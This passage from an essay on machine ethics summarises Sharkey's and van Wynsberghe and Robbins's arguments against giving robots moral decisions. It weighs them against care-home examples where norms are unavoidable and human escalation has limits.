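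### The case against giving robots moral decisions

Some critics argue that robots shouldn't make moral decisions, whether they follow encoded rules, learn from human demonstration or combine the two.

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey examines robots whose makers call them ethical or minimally ethical, and finds that they work only in very restricted settings. She thinks much of their behaviour concerns safety more than morality, and that calling it ethical therefore encourages people to trust the robots too much. Because good moral decisions require an understanding of people and situations that robots lack, she concludes that it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand such decisions than to try to make them moral.

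Her point about vocabulary applies to some of the work above. Huang and colleagues call the filter they used to prevent collisions a safety filter, and don't claim that it makes the robot ethical. Her premise about understanding is harder to test. Jindal and colleagues' results support it for models from 2025, though better scores since then might weaken it. But if understanding requires caring about what happens to people, as Sharkey argues in related work on the biological basis of morality, no benchmark score could refute her premise.

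Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, put the burden of proof on the builders. They examine the usual reasons for giving robots moral reasoning and find them inadequate:

- To prevent harm, engineers need to make robots safe, which doesn't require the robots to reason about morality. Lift doors that reopen when they touch someone are a simple example.
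- To win public trust, a robot has to be reliable. Trust in the fuller sense belongs between people.
- The claim that machines could reason better than people presupposes an agreed standard of good moral reasoning.
- Researchers who want to understand human morality can build such machines without selling them.

In "Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents", Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins conclude that companies shouldn't develop moral robots for the market until somebody offers better reasons for making them. They accept that robots will work in places where moral questions arise, such as hospitals, but deny that the robots must therefore answer those questions.

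The usual reply is that ordinary tasks already involve norms. In an example from Scientific American, two residents of an assisted-living home want the television remote at the same time to watch different programmes. The robot gives it to the one who missed out the day before, and explains why. If the home had forbidden the robot to make such decisions and the robot had put the remote on a table instead, the resident who could walk faster would get it every day. The delivery robot that meets two people talking in a corridor can't avoid norms either.

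This reply shows that designers can't keep norms out of a robot's work, but not that the robot has to make the moral decision. The manager of the home could decide that residents take turns, and the robot would only need to keep track of whose turn it was. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept that, as well as a filter whose limits people have set. Their objection has more force against interpreted principles, because a model then decides in each case whether privacy or safety matters more.

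But managers can't settle everything beforehand, for the same reasons that engineers can't list every exception. When the resident in the bathroom stops answering, a robot that isn't allowed to decide what to do can still call a nurse. This is often the best design, and it fits the Andersons' view that machines shouldn't act alone where ethicists disagree. But the nurse may misjudge the situation, as Waymo's remote assistant did in Austin.

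How much a care home would lose by following Sharkey's advice depends on who would be there without the robot. Sharkey's objection would be strong if the robot replaced a night nurse, because residents would lose someone who understands their situation. But if the corridor would otherwise be empty at night, a robot that detects a fall and raises the alarm could save a life with very little moral judgement.
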